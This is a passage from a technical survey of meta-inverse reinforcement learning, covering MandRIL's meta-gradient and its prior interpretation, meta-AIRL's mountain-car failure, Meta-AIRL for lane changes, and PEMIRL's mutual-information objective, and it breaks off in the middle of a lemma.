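5. Compute the adapted reward r_φ, solve for its maximum-entropy policy, and compare the expected visits with those in the test demonstrations.
6. Differentiate the test loss back through the inner step, add up the results over the batch, and update θ.

Each round therefore requires solving two planning problems per task, one before the inner step and one after it. Xu and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks in their image-based grid world, so each update of θ requires solving 32 planning problems. With three inner steps, the number rises to 64.

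The demonstrated visits can come from recorded trajectories. If the true reward of a training task is available, one can instead compute the expert's expected visits exactly, as if there were infinitely many demonstrations. Xu and colleagues allow both, and for the grid world they stored the optimal policy and its visits for all 1,000 training tasks. A new task always has only a few demonstrations, and adapting to it means repeating steps 2 to 4 from the learned θ.

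### Differentiating through the planner

Let J_θ be the matrix of derivatives of the rewards with respect to the parameters, with one row per parameter and one column per state-action pair. The inner gradient is

∇Lᵗʳ(θ) = J_θ (E_θ[μ] − μ_tr),

and the meta-gradient for one task is

∇θ Lᵗᵉˢᵗ(φ) = (I − αH) J_φ (E_φ[μ] − μ_test).

From right to left, the formula compares the adapted policy's visits with the test demonstrations, converts the difference into a gradient at φ, and corrects for the fact that θ also influenced the inner step. The correction contains the Hessian of the inner loss,

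H = Σᵢ (E_θ[μ] − μ_tr)ᵢ ∇²r_θ,ᵢ + J_θ C J_θᵀ,

where i runs over state-action pairs. The sum reflects the curvature of the network, and vanishes if the reward is linear in its parameters. The matrix C describes how expected visits respond to the reward: its entry Cᵢⱼ is the derivative of the expected visits to pair i with respect to the reward of pair j.

C turns out to be the covariance matrix of the visits. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(μ_τ · r). Raising the reward of pair j by a small amount ε therefore multiplies the probability of each trajectory by about 1 + ε(μ_τ,ⱼ − E[μⱼ]). Trajectories that visit j more often than average become more likely, and the others less likely. The expected visits to pair i change by ε times

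Cᵢⱼ = E[μᵢμⱼ] − E[μᵢ] E[μⱼ].

In the house, the hall and the kitchen doorway are on the same route, so a higher reward in the hall also increases visits to the doorway. The cells to the left and right of the rug are on alternative routes, so a higher reward on the left reduces visits to the right.

The formula in the main text leaves out these connections. It replaces C with a diagonal matrix D, whose entries are the derivatives of each pair's visits with respect to its own reward. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues derive the full covariance matrix, of which D is the diagonal. The two matrices would be equal if visits to different pairs were uncorrelated, which is hardly possible when trajectories are connected paths. The main text also has the second derivative of the loss where the appendix has the second derivative of the reward. The second derivative of the loss already includes the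 covariance term, so the formula in the main text subtracts that term twice.

The covariance formula, like the trajectory formula it is based on, is exact only for deterministic dynamics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the general version by splitting the variation in a trajectory's return into a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to the environment. Only the part due to the agent's choices enters the second derivative.

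For a grid of 400 cells with eight moves each, C has more than ten million entries. But as with the Hessian, one only needs its product with a vector v. Cv is the rate at which expected visits change as the reward moves in the direction v, so one could approximate it by changing the reward slightly in that direction, planning again, and comparing the visits.

This shortcut still requires an exact planner. When the policy is a neural network, differentiating through it involves the inverse of another Hessian, which has a row and a column for every policy parameter. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) address this bottleneck for single-task IRL in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the Hessian is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix, which one can estimate from sampled trajectories using only first derivatives. The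 proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward and that the network can represent such a policy. Compressing the matrix to m rows reduces storage for d parameters from the order of d² to md. They tested the method on two small control problems, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. MandRIL adds an outer loop over tasks to this single-task problem.

### One step by hand

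To illustrate what a learned starting point does, suppose a reward has two weights. Each dirt tile on a route earns the first weight, reaching a certain building earns the second, and everything else earns nothing. In the training tasks, the demonstrators always prefer dirt to grass, while the building is sometimes the goal and sometimes an obstacle. Meta-training has produced the starting weights (2, 0). The first is positive because dirt is good in every task, and the second is zero because the building could be good or bad.

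In the new task, the demonstrator chooses between two routes. The chosen route has one fewer dirt tile than the other, and it reaches the building, which the other does not. The difference in features is (−1, +1), so under the maximum-entropy model the probability of this choice is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(w_dirt − w_goal)).

With a step size of 1, the inner step adds (1 − p) × (−1, +1) to the weights. Starting from (0, 0), where p is 0.5, the step gives (−0.5, 0.5). This reward wrongly implies that the demonstrator dislikes dirt, when the route with more dirt just went to the wrong place. Starting from (2, 0), where p is only 0.12, the step is larger and gives about (1.12, 0.88), so the reward still favors dirt and now favors the building too.

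A test demonstration can distinguish the two results. Suppose that elsewhere in the same task, two routes reach the building and the demonstrator takes the one with an extra dirt tile.

| | Start (0, 0) | Learned start (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after one step | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.12, 0.88) |
| Probability of the choice used for adapting | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the test choice | 0.38 | 0.75 |

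The uninformed start does better on the demonstration used for adapting. If meta-training used the same demonstrations for both losses, it would favour starts from which the reward fits those demonstrations quickly, whether or not the fit is right. Using held-out demonstrations for one of the losses makes it favour starts that lead to the correct interpretation.

The meta-gradient can also be computed by hand. At (1.12, 0.88), the gradient of the test loss is (−0.246, 0), since the two test routes differ only in dirt. The first-order variant of MAML would therefore raise only the starting dirt weight. Here the extra dirt tile and the goal lie on competing routes, so each has variance p(1 − p) = 0.105 and their covariance is −0.105. With the full correction, the meta-gradient becomes (−0.220, −0.026), so gradient descent also raises the starting goal weight. A higher goal weight makes the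 demonstrated route more probable, so the inner step is smaller and lowers the dirt weight less. The diagonal matrix from the main text omits this indirect effect and gives a meta-gradient of (−0.220, 0).

### Is the starting point a prior?

Xu and colleagues describe the learned starting point as a prior over what demonstrators want, although the algorithm contains no probability distribution over rewards. They rely on *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a few gradient steps can have the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point.

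With one parameter, the argument is short. Let the loss be ½h(φ − φ*)², where φ* is the value the data favour and h is the curvature. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to φ* by 1 − αh, so after k steps from θ

φ = φ* + (1 − αh)ᵏ (θ − φ*).

This is a weighted average of θ and φ*. So is the shrinkage estimate for a Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance q, which gives θ a weight of 1/(1 + hq). The two estimates are equal when

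q = ((1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1) / h.

In the earlier shrinkage example, a single observation of 3 led to an estimate of 0.6, and the curvature was 1/4. One gradient step of size 0.8 from 0 gives the same estimate, 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, without any penalty. After five steps, the estimate is 2.0 and the implied prior variance is 8.2. After 20 steps, the estimate is 2.97 and the implied prior variance is 343, so the starting point hardly affects the estimate.

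The equivalence is exact for quadratic losses, such as squared error in linear regression. Even then, the variance of the implied prior depends on h, and so on the task's own data, whereas a real prior is fixed before any data arrive. For one step, q is α/(1 − αh), so the implied prior has the largest variance in the directions where the data are most informative. Because MandRIL uses average visits, the number of demonstrations doesn't change the weight of the start if the curvature and the number of steps stay the same, as with the averaged penalty of Gleave and Habryka.

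The IRL loss is not quadratic, even with a linear reward, because the curvature of log Z changes with the weights. In the dirt example, the curvature along the direction of the step is 0.5 at (0, 0) and 0.21 at (2, 0), so the formula for quadratic losses implies prior variances of 2.0 and 1.27. The Gaussian priors that would produce the two results have variances of 1.86 and 1.57. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but overstates the difference between the two starts.

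The Gaussian reading fits deep networks much less well, since their loss can have many minima. Grant and colleagues note that in the nonlinear case, the adapted parameters need not be the most probable ones overall. Xu and colleagues accept this and call the Gaussian reading a coarse approximation for deep networks. The learned starting point favours rewards that a few adaptation steps can reach, but it does not give the probability of a particular reward.

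The number of inner steps also affects how much the starting point influences the result. In the dirt example, the dirt weight is still slightly positive after four steps from (2, 0) and becomes negative on the fifth. The sum of the two weights stays at 2 regardless of the number of steps, because a single choice between the routes gives no information about that sum. Xu and colleagues trained with one or a few inner steps but found that results on new tasks kept improving with up to 20. Their inner step sizes in the grid world were 0.001 or 0.0005, so each step changed the network very little. The number of steps used in training apparently implied a tighter prior than the new tasks required.

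Penalizing distance from the initial parameters can keep them influential regardless of the number of steps. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) combines this penalty with a meta-learned starting point, θ̄, to infer a reward while the demonstrator is still acting. At every observed action, the algorithm adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖² to the loss, discounted like the data. In one example, an observer has to predict where an armed attacker is heading before the trajectory is complete.

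Neither version keeps several explanations. After adapting, MandRIL has only one reward for the path round the rug. Grant and colleagues suggest correcting for this during meta-training with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the single adapted point with a Gaussian around it. Xu and colleagues left a more fully Bayesian treatment of rewards to future work.

### Rewards from pixels in SpriteWorld

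Xu and colleagues tested whether a learned starting point helps when the reward network takes images as input. Their first environment, SpriteWorld, is an overhead map with terrain, plus units and buildings from the video game StarCraft. A convolutional network takes an 80 × 80 pixel image and produces a reward for each of 400 grid cells. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, for at most 15 steps.

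Each task uses three of 100 objects, called sprites, which allows 161,700 combinations. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The penalty is 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for a grass tile and 1 for a dirt tile. Every task therefore shares the preference for dirt, while the role of each sprite changes from task to task, as the building's role did in the two-weight example.

Meta-training used 1,000 tasks, and the evaluation used 32 others. For each evaluation task, the algorithm received demonstrations in one map and adapted its reward. Xu and colleagues then applied the reward to a second map with the same sprites in different places. To succeed there, the network must identify which sprite the demonstrator was heading for, because a memorised path would no longer lead to the goal.

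They measured performance by the expected value difference. This is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the best policy for the inferred reward, with both evaluated using the true reward, so zero is a perfect score. Unlike a direct comparison of rewards, this measure ignores shaping and other differences that do not affect behaviour in the test map.

When familiar sprites appeared in new combinations, MandRIL did about as well on the rearranged maps as on the maps used for the demonstrations. Its advantage was largest with fewer than ten demonstrations. The next-best method, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL from a random start, needed 20 or more demonstrations to match it. Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test with sprites that had not appeared in training.

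The experiments compared MandRIL with two "black-box" meta-learners, which have no inner gradient step and so must learn the whole adaptation procedure from data. One received the demonstrated visits as an extra image channel. The other was a recurrent network that read the demonstrated positions in sequence. Both could produce a good reward for the map with the demonstrations but did poorly once the sprites moved. The recurrent network's value difference was above 60. If the measure is in the same units as the terrain costs, an agent would have to spend more than eight of its 15 steps on obstacles instead of dirt to lose that much.

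A likely reason is that a black-box network can learn to put high reward wherever the demonstrator went, which works in the first map but not in the second. In MandRIL, demonstrations affect the reward only through gradient updates to weights that the network applies to the whole image, so an update that raises the reward of one sprite carries over to other maps that contain it. But Xu and colleagues had to adapt both black-box methods to IRL themselves, since no earlier method addressed the same problem, so the comparison is evidence only against these two designs with 1,000 training tasks.

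### Picking things up in simulated houses

The other environment is a set of simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. The agent's state is its position on a grid and the direction it faces. The reward network receives a panoramic first-person view in which every pixel is labelled with one of 61 object classes, so it does not have to recognise objects from their colours. In a navigation task (NAV), the agent has to reach an object or a room. In a pick-and-place task (PICK), it has to reach an object, pick it up and take it somewhere else, such as taking a cup to the bedroom.

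Xu and colleagues used 1,004 of 1,413 tasks for meta-training. Another 236 took place in the same houses but combined objects and destinations in new ways. The remaining tasks took place in houses outside the training set. Each new task came with five demonstrations. In earlier work on these houses, the agent always began in the same place, so a learner could succeed by memorising the demonstrated path. Xu and colleagues prevented this by starting each episode with a random walk.

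The following success rates, in percent, are for new tasks in the training houses. They are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | PICK | NAV | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copying actions) | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| IRL after average-gradient pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 |

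Training from scratch is a stronger baseline than one would expect with only five demonstrations. The demonstrations cover few of the views in a house, but the network processes all of them, about 2,258 on average, because the planner needs a reward for every state. MandRIL still improves the success rate by 9.9 points on PICK. On NAV, where training from scratch already succeeds in 87.9% of cases, the gain is 2.8 points. If the 236 tasks divide about evenly between PICK and NAV, the gains amount to roughly 12 tasks on PICK and only three on NAV, so the support for the method comes from the PICK result.

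MandRIL's published total cannot be right if all the methods faced the same mix of tasks, because its overall lead over training from scratch, 11.9 points, is larger than its lead on either kind of task. The other rows imply that PICK and NAV had nearly equal weight, which would make MandRIL's total about 71.5% and its lead about six points. The published total for the other houses, 82.6%, is also too high, since the same check gives about 80%. Neither correction changes the ranking of the methods.

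Before adapting, MandRIL succeeds in 6% of PICK tasks (last row of the table), which confirms that it does not simply learn a good general reward. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, the values implied by the starting reward showed no sign of a pick-and-place task. After a few gradient steps on the demonstrations, the values led the agent to a vase and, once it had picked up the vase, to the living room.

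### Why ordinary pre-training did harm

A simpler way to use old tasks is to train a single network on all of them, following the average gradient, and then fine-tune it on the new task. In the houses, this lowered the success rate by 5.1 points on PICK and 4.2 on NAV compared with a random start. This is called negative transfer, where using data from earlier tasks makes performance worse. In SpriteWorld, pre-training on the full set of tasks also hurt performance, while pre-training on a single task made little difference.

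A possible explanation is that objects change roles between tasks. If a building is the goal in some tasks and an obstacle in others, a network that must fit all tasks at once gains little from telling that building apart from the rest. It may lose features that a new task needs, and fine-tuning then has to relearn them from five demonstrations. MAML trains the network to keep such features, because the loss after the inner step depends on them.

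Few-shot image classification has a similar problem, since class 1 may be dogs in one task and ships in the next. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) includes a version of MAML with no inner steps, which is ordinary training on a succession of small tasks. Classifiers built on the resulting network did worse than classifiers built on a random one. Pre-training with consistent labels avoids this conflict, and its results are much closer to MAML's. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared the two using the same architecture and optimiser, and found that, on average, pre-training did better when tasks were similar and MAML did better when they were diverse, though the difference was typically small. IRL tasks with different goals are more like the case of conflicting labels.

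Learned starting points for rewards are still used, but in much easier settings than a deep reward network with a planner inside. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts reward models for chatbots to individual users. Each user's reward is a weighted combination of two shared base rewards, and the inner step changes only the two weights. The data are direct comparisons between replies, so no planning is involved.

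On a dataset of 1,287 people with about six conversations each, the adapted model correctly predicted which reply a new user preferred in 64.9% of cases. A single model for everybody reached 64.2%, and fitting each user's weights without meta-learning reached 63.1%. With so little data per person, personalisation helped only when it began from a learned starting point, and the gain was 0.7 percentage points.

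MAML and MandRIL minimise the sum of the test losses, so common types of task influence the starting point more than rare ones. Cai and colleagues also changed this outer objective, giving more weight to users whose loss is still high after adaptation. Without this change, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 64.5%. For a household robot, the equivalent would be to give more weight to errands for which the current starting point works badly.

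### What MandRIL needs during training

MandRIL's results depend on exact planning. Both of its environments are grids with known dynamics, from which the algorithm could compute expected visits. It has to do this for every training task, before and after each inner step, so it needs access to the training environments as well as recorded demonstrations. In a 2026 comparison of few-shot methods, *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang say this requirement is often impractical. For example, demonstrations of a robot cleaning many differently furnished rooms may exist even though the rooms would be difficult to recreate.

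## Learned starting points when the dynamics are unknown

MandRIL needs a finite list of state-action pairs and known transition probabilities to count expected visits exactly. But a car on a hill has a continuous position and speed, and its dynamics are often available only through a simulator.

AIRL needs only the simulator. Its policy drives the car, and the discriminator compares the states that the policy reached with those in the demonstrations. A reward network can score any position and speed, so nobody has to list them. MandRIL calculates the policy from the reward, but AIRL has to train a second network as the policy. That network is still training while the reward is being learned, and the reward's gradient is accurate only if the policy is close to the one that the current reward implies.

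### Reptile with AIRL inside

To use MAML here, one would have to differentiate through every update inside AIRL, including the reinforcement learning. Gleave and Habryka instead chose Reptile, which requires much less computation and which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). Gleave and Habryka's combination, meta-AIRL, repeats three steps:

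1. Draw a training task and copy the shared reward parameters θ.
2. Run N steps of AIRL on that task's demonstrations, which turns the copy into φ.
3. Move the shared parameters part of the way to the result: θ ← θ + ε(φ − θ), with ε between 0 and 1.

On a new task, AIRL starts from the final θ.

The problem that led Gleave and Habryka to drop the penalty on parameters appears even in a tiny network that computes the reward abx from an input x. The parameters (a, b) = (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give 4x, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25x. Reptile also averages parameters, but only those of networks trained for N steps from the same starting point, so they have had less time to diverge.

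With one inner step (N = 1), Reptile is the same as training one network on all the tasks. In the earlier example with losses ½φ² and 0.1(φ − 10)² and a step size of 1, it then settles at 1.67, where the sum of the losses is smallest. With ten steps it settles at 4.7, and as N grows it approaches 5, halfway between the two solutions. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile moves toward the point with the smallest average squared distance to the tasks' solutions. In the example it does not find the starting point 10, from which one step is enough for either task, but ten steps from 4.7 solve the first task exactly and leave a loss of 0.03 on the second.

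Nichol and colleagues also give a more careful analysis for small steps. The average Reptile update contains two terms: the gradient of the average loss, with weight N, and an alignment term, with weight ½N(N − 1)α, where α is the inner step size. The alignment term makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also reduces the loss on another. This is why Reptile does not need separate test demonstrations for each task. But the analysis assumes each batch has a fixed loss function, whereas AIRL's loss changes whenever the policy does.

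### What to do with the policy

The three steps do not specify which policy AIRL should start with when it moves to another task. Gleave and Habryka tried two options. In the first, called *random*, the policy starts from random parameters each time. They expected this to work only in simple environments, where a random agent can cover most of the state space. In the house, a robot that moves at random may never reach the kitchen, and the discriminator would learn little more than that the demonstrator leaves the hall.

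In the *task-specific* version, each training task keeps its own policy, which resumes training whenever that task is drawn. The reward network therefore learns to work with policies at many levels of skill. But the shared reward parameters change every round, while a task's policy changes only when its task is drawn. With 1,000 tasks drawn one at a time, a policy would go about 1,000 rounds between updates and might by then be poorly suited to the current reward. Gleave and Habryka suggest training on small batches of tasks to limit this.

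### The two-flag mountain car

Meta-AIRL was tested on a variant of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. This version has two hills with a flag on each. Reaching the goal flag earns 100 points, and touching the other flag, a decoy, loses 100. Either flag ends the episode, and using the engine carries a small quadratic penalty.

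The test has two versions with two tasks each. In the fixed version, the goal is always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. In the variable version, one task is to reach the blue flag and the other is to reach the red flag, and the goal changes sides at random between episodes. The state includes the positions of both flags, so the policy has the information it needs to choose a hill.

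When the side was fixed, single-task AIRL and meta-AIRL both produced near-optimal policies. Single-task AIRL needed only a handful of demonstrations, so meta-learning could add little. When the side varied, single-task AIRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL also failed. Reptile moves the starting point towards what AIRL has learned, so it cannot find a good starting point if AIRL makes no consistent progress.

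Meta-AIRL failed under favourable conditions. The plotted scores are the best of five random seeds, and the fine-tuning task, reaching the blue flag, was also one of the two meta-training tasks. Because of this overlap, success in the fixed version is not evidence that meta-AIRL can handle a new task.

### Is it mode collapse?

Gleave and Habryka attribute the failure to the expert having two optimal trajectories, one up each hill. They conjecture that the failure is related to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce examples, such as images, that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. A generator trained on pictures of cats and dogs may produce only cats. AIRL's policy corresponds to the generator, and it might similarly learn to climb only one hill.

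There is some theoretical support for this. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) classifies AIRL as minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p),

where q is the distribution of the policy's behaviour and p that of the expert's. If an expert goes left or right with equal probability, a policy that always goes left has a reverse KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. With the roles of p and q exchanged, the divergence is infinite, because the policy gives half of the expert's behaviour zero probability. Minimising the reverse version therefore tolerates missing behaviours. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) recommends it for this reason, since a policy that averages two safe routes round an obstacle may hit the obstacle. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, dispute that AIRL minimises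 the reverse divergence between state distributions.

Even if AIRL does minimise the reverse KL divergence, the argument does not fit the mountain car well. The expert goes left only when the goal is on the left. A policy that always goes left heads for the decoy in half of its episodes, which the expert almost never does, so its reverse KL divergence is very large. If the policy did collapse, the likely cause was the training process, not the objective. The reward is also harder to learn when the goal's side varies, because the network has to learn that the value of being on the left depends on which flag is there, whereas with a fixed side it only has to learn that further left is better. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

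Later work has tested a related problem with several equally good solutions. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) combined AIRL with a policy made of ten components, each able to specialise in a different solution. On a path-planning task with many efficient routes, this method learned varied and precise paths. This suggests that part of AIRL's difficulty comes from policies that can represent only one solution.

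The learned reward was still limited. When Freymuth and colleagues used it to train new policies with 25 components, the policies mostly found routes that the original policy had already found. Their own method, V-IRL, adds up the outputs of successive discriminators instead of keeping only the last one, and new policies trained on its reward found additional good routes. None of these experiments changed the situation between episodes, as the mountain-car test does by moving the goal, so they do not establish what went wrong in that test.

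Policies can also lose behaviours without adversarial training. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, on seven tasks whose demonstrations were balanced between solutions. In one of them, Push-T, the policy used the same solution in 97.6% of its runs. So a collapse in the mountain-car test would not by itself show that the discriminator caused it.

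Gleave and Habryka suggested using remedies from GAN research. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) does this for robots whose policies copy only part of a demonstrated movement. It uses a Wasserstein loss, which still gives the policy a useful gradient when the discriminator is very accurate, and a discriminator that takes several consecutive observations as input. Yu and colleagues infer a context variable, which is another way to handle mixed behaviour.

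### Rewards that fail for a new policy

Gleave and Habryka also found that even when AIRL's own policy performed well, training another policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points. This is a serious problem for meta-IRL, because the reward is the part that is supposed to transfer.

Fu and colleagues noted that AIRL's final rewards are hard to optimise from scratch. At each stage, the discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from the current policy. Late in training, the household robot takes nearly the right route, so the discriminator concentrates on small deviations from it. It may lose what it learned earlier about distant rooms, where an untrained policy is likely to wander. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) gives a similar explanation and uses several discriminators to address the problem. Fu and colleagues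 reduced it by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. Their success with the disabled ant shows that a new policy can sometimes learn from an AIRL reward.

Ni and colleagues trained new policies on the simulated cheetah using rewards learned from one demonstration. The policy trained on AIRL's reward earned −3% of the expert's return, compared with 96% for maximum-entropy IRL and 102% for their own method, f-IRL. But AIRL's original policy had reached only 19%, so AIRL was already performing poorly before its reward was reused. The other two results are more informative because they show that one demonstration can be enough to learn a reusable reward for continuous control, at least when the task is just to run forwards.

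### Meta-AIRL for changing lanes

Gleave and Habryka thought that meta-learning the policy together with the reward might help, but expected this to require better meta-reinforcement learning first. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2021) tried it on simulated driving with Meta-AIRL, which applies Reptile to both the discriminator and the policy. After AIRL has trained on each task, the shared discriminator moves halfway to the average result and the shared policy moves a quarter of the way. Within each task, the discriminator gets 50 updates for every policy update so that it can provide useful rewards early. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) instead used several policy updates for each discriminator update.

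The driving policy chooses a gap in the next lane and decides whether to move into it now. It receives 44 numbers describing its own car and the surrounding traffic, such as positions and speeds. Wang and colleagues programmed simulated experts with three driving styles. They used 3,000 demonstrations each of the conservative and neutral styles for meta-training, and kept the aggressive style for testing, with 5 to 50 demonstrations.

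The experiment compared Meta-AIRL with a model pre-trained on both training styles and with AIRL from a random start. All three trained on the same aggressive demonstrations and then drove 300 test episodes. Meta-AIRL had the highest success rate and needed only about ten demonstrations to perform satisfactorily. Its driving also most closely resembled the aggressive expert's. The following table gives the distance between each model's distribution and the expert's; lower values are better.

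| Quantity | Meta-AIRL | Pre-training | AIRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The aggressive style lies outside the range between the two training styles, so averaging them would not reproduce it. However, the test covers only one new task after two training tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that Meta-AIRL earned more total reward, but the success rates and the table are better evidence because they calculate this reward from the discriminator's output. The totals are not comparable if each model is scored by its own discriminator, and under ideal training the reward would be zero everywhere.

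The driving results partly address the 2018 failure. The demonstrations include yielding, overtaking and abandoning a lane change, and the right choice depends on visible traffic, much as the right hill depends on visible flags. With 3,000 demonstrations per style, the policies succeeded in nearly all episodes during meta-training, which is evidence against the broad claim that AIRL works only when the expert has one kind of behaviour. But a policy that always yielded might also complete most lane changes, and the speed and acceleration figures do not show how often the model used each manoeuvre.

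The driving tasks also avoid the hardest feature of the mountain-car test, where reaching the flag earns 100 points in one task and loses 100 in the other. All three driving styles aim to change lanes without a crash, and differ in how boldly they do it. Wang and colleagues describe Gleave and Habryka's work as limited to discrete, tabular problems and do not discuss the mountain-car result.

The driving experiment also does not address the problem of new policies failing on the learned reward. Meta-AIRL's policy starts from meta-learned parameters and adapts alongside the reward, so its good driving could come mostly from those initial parameters. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy from scratch on the adapted reward, which would be necessary to find out.

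## Inferring a task code from one demonstration

Meta-AIRL has to run AIRL again for each new task, although from a better starting point. In 2019, Yu and colleagues introduced Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL), which replaces this adaptation with a neural network that takes a single demonstration as input and outputs a short list of numbers, the context variable m. A shared reward function takes m as an extra input. In the house, m might encode where an errand ends. The reward function would already contain what all errands have in common, such as the penalty for crossing a rug, so the network would only have to infer the destination from one path to the kitchen.

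PEMIRL trains three networks together. The inference network q(m | τ) takes a trajectory τ and outputs a probability distribution over task codes m. The reward network f(s, a, m) scores action a in state s for the task that m represents, and the policy π(a | s, m) chooses actions for that task.

PEMIRL can learn from an unsorted collection of demonstrations, so a household could provide a year of recordings without labeling the task in each one. MandRIL needs demonstrations grouped by task, because it adapts on some from each group and tests on the others. Besides demonstrations, PEMIRL needs only a simulator, as AIRL does. But it assumes that each recording shows a single task, and that all tasks have the same states, actions, dynamics and distribution of starting states.

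### How the code can end up unused

Adding m as an input to AIRL does not guarantee that the reward will depend on it. Suppose half of the recordings end in the kitchen and half in the bedroom, and q assigns codes at random. A reward that is high in both rooms, whatever the code, leads the maximum-entropy policy to each room half the time. The policy then produces the same mixture of trajectories as the demonstrator, and the discriminator cannot distinguish them. Training has converged, but the reward inferred from a new demonstration of a trip to the kitchen is just as high in the bedroom.

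*InfoGAIL* (2017) dealt with the same problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a discriminator but does not try to recover a reward. It added a term that favours policies whose behaviour reveals which code they are using. Yu and colleagues apply this idea to the reward function. They measure how much a trajectory reveals about its code by the mutual information

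I(m; τ) = E[log p_θ(m | τ) − log p(m)].

Here θ denotes the reward network's parameters, and p(m) is the probability of code m before a trajectory is observed. The maximum-entropy model gives the distribution of trajectories for each code, p_θ(τ | m), and Bayes' theorem turns this into p_θ(m | τ), the probability of the code given the trajectory. If there are two equally likely codes and the reward does not depend on m, each code still has probability 1/2 after a trajectory is observed, so the mutual information is zero. If every trajectory identifies its code with certainty, the mutual information is log 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for two codes.

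### Two matching conditions

High mutual information does not ensure that a reward fits the demonstrations. A reward that sends the robot to the cellar for one code and to the garden for the other would maximize mutual information, even if nobody had demonstrated either errand. Yu and colleagues therefore add two conditions based on the KL divergence.

- **Behaviour condition:** for each code, the trajectories that the reward predicts should match the expert's, so E[KL(p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m))] = 0, where p_E is the distribution of the expert's trajectories.
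- **Code condition:** the inference network should agree with the codes that the reward implies, so E[KL(p_θ(m | τ) ‖ q(m | τ))] = 0.

The behaviour condition is the usual maximum-likelihood objective of maximum-entropy IRL, applied to each task. The code condition makes q suitable for inferring task codes from new demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues turn the conditions into penalties with weights α and β and minimise

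−I(m; τ) + α E[KL(p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m))] + β E[KL(p_θ(m | τ) ‖ q(m | τ))].

The difficulty is p_θ(m | τ), which they cannot compute. Its logarithm appears with a minus sign in −I and with a plus sign in the code penalty, so at β = 1 it cancels. With α = 1 as well, and without the constant entropy of p(m), what remains is to maximise

−E[KL(p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m))] + L_info, where L_info = E[log q(m | τ)].

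L_info is the average log-probability that q assigns to the code that produced a trajectory, with codes drawn from p(m) and trajectories from p_θ(τ | m). In the two-errand example, L_info cannot exceed log(1/2) ≈ −0.69 if the reward does not depend on m. It approaches zero if the code can be determined from the trajectory and q assigns that code a probability close to 1.

In the experiments, L_info has a weight of 0.1. The paper's appendix describes this as a change in β, but p_θ(m | τ) cancels only at β = 1. The weight instead corresponds to α = 10 and β = 1, so matching the demonstrations counts for ten times as much as in the derivation.

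### Using the policy as a source of samples

Both remaining terms contain the distribution

p_θ(τ | m) = exp(Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ, m)) / Z(m),

whose normalising constant is intractable in continuous control. AIRL takes care of the behaviour term, with m as an additional input to the discriminator. L_info still requires trajectories from p_θ(τ | m), and the paper's first lemma shows where to get them.

**Lemma 1.** If the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the reward log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, then the policy's trajectories for code m have the distribution p_θ(τ | m).

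The proof uses AIRL's result that this reward equals f − log π. The policy therefore maximises its return under f plus an entropy bonus, and in a deterministic environment the solution is the maximum-entropy model.

With random dynamics, a trained policy's runs would no longer be samples from the model, because the trajectory formula assigns too much probability to lucky outcomes. In Gleave and Toyer's example of a risky shortcut, the formula predicts that the agent often takes the shortcut, while a trained policy would avoid it.

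Given these samples, training q is ordinary supervised learning because every run of the policy comes with the code that produced it, whereas the true code of a demonstration is unknown. The gradient for q's parameters ψ is the average of ∇_ψ log q(m | τ) over these runs.

The reward is harder to train because θ affects L_info only by changing which trajectories occur, and a batch of recorded trajectories stays the same when θ changes.

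**Lemma 2.** The gradient of L_info with respect to the reward's parameters is

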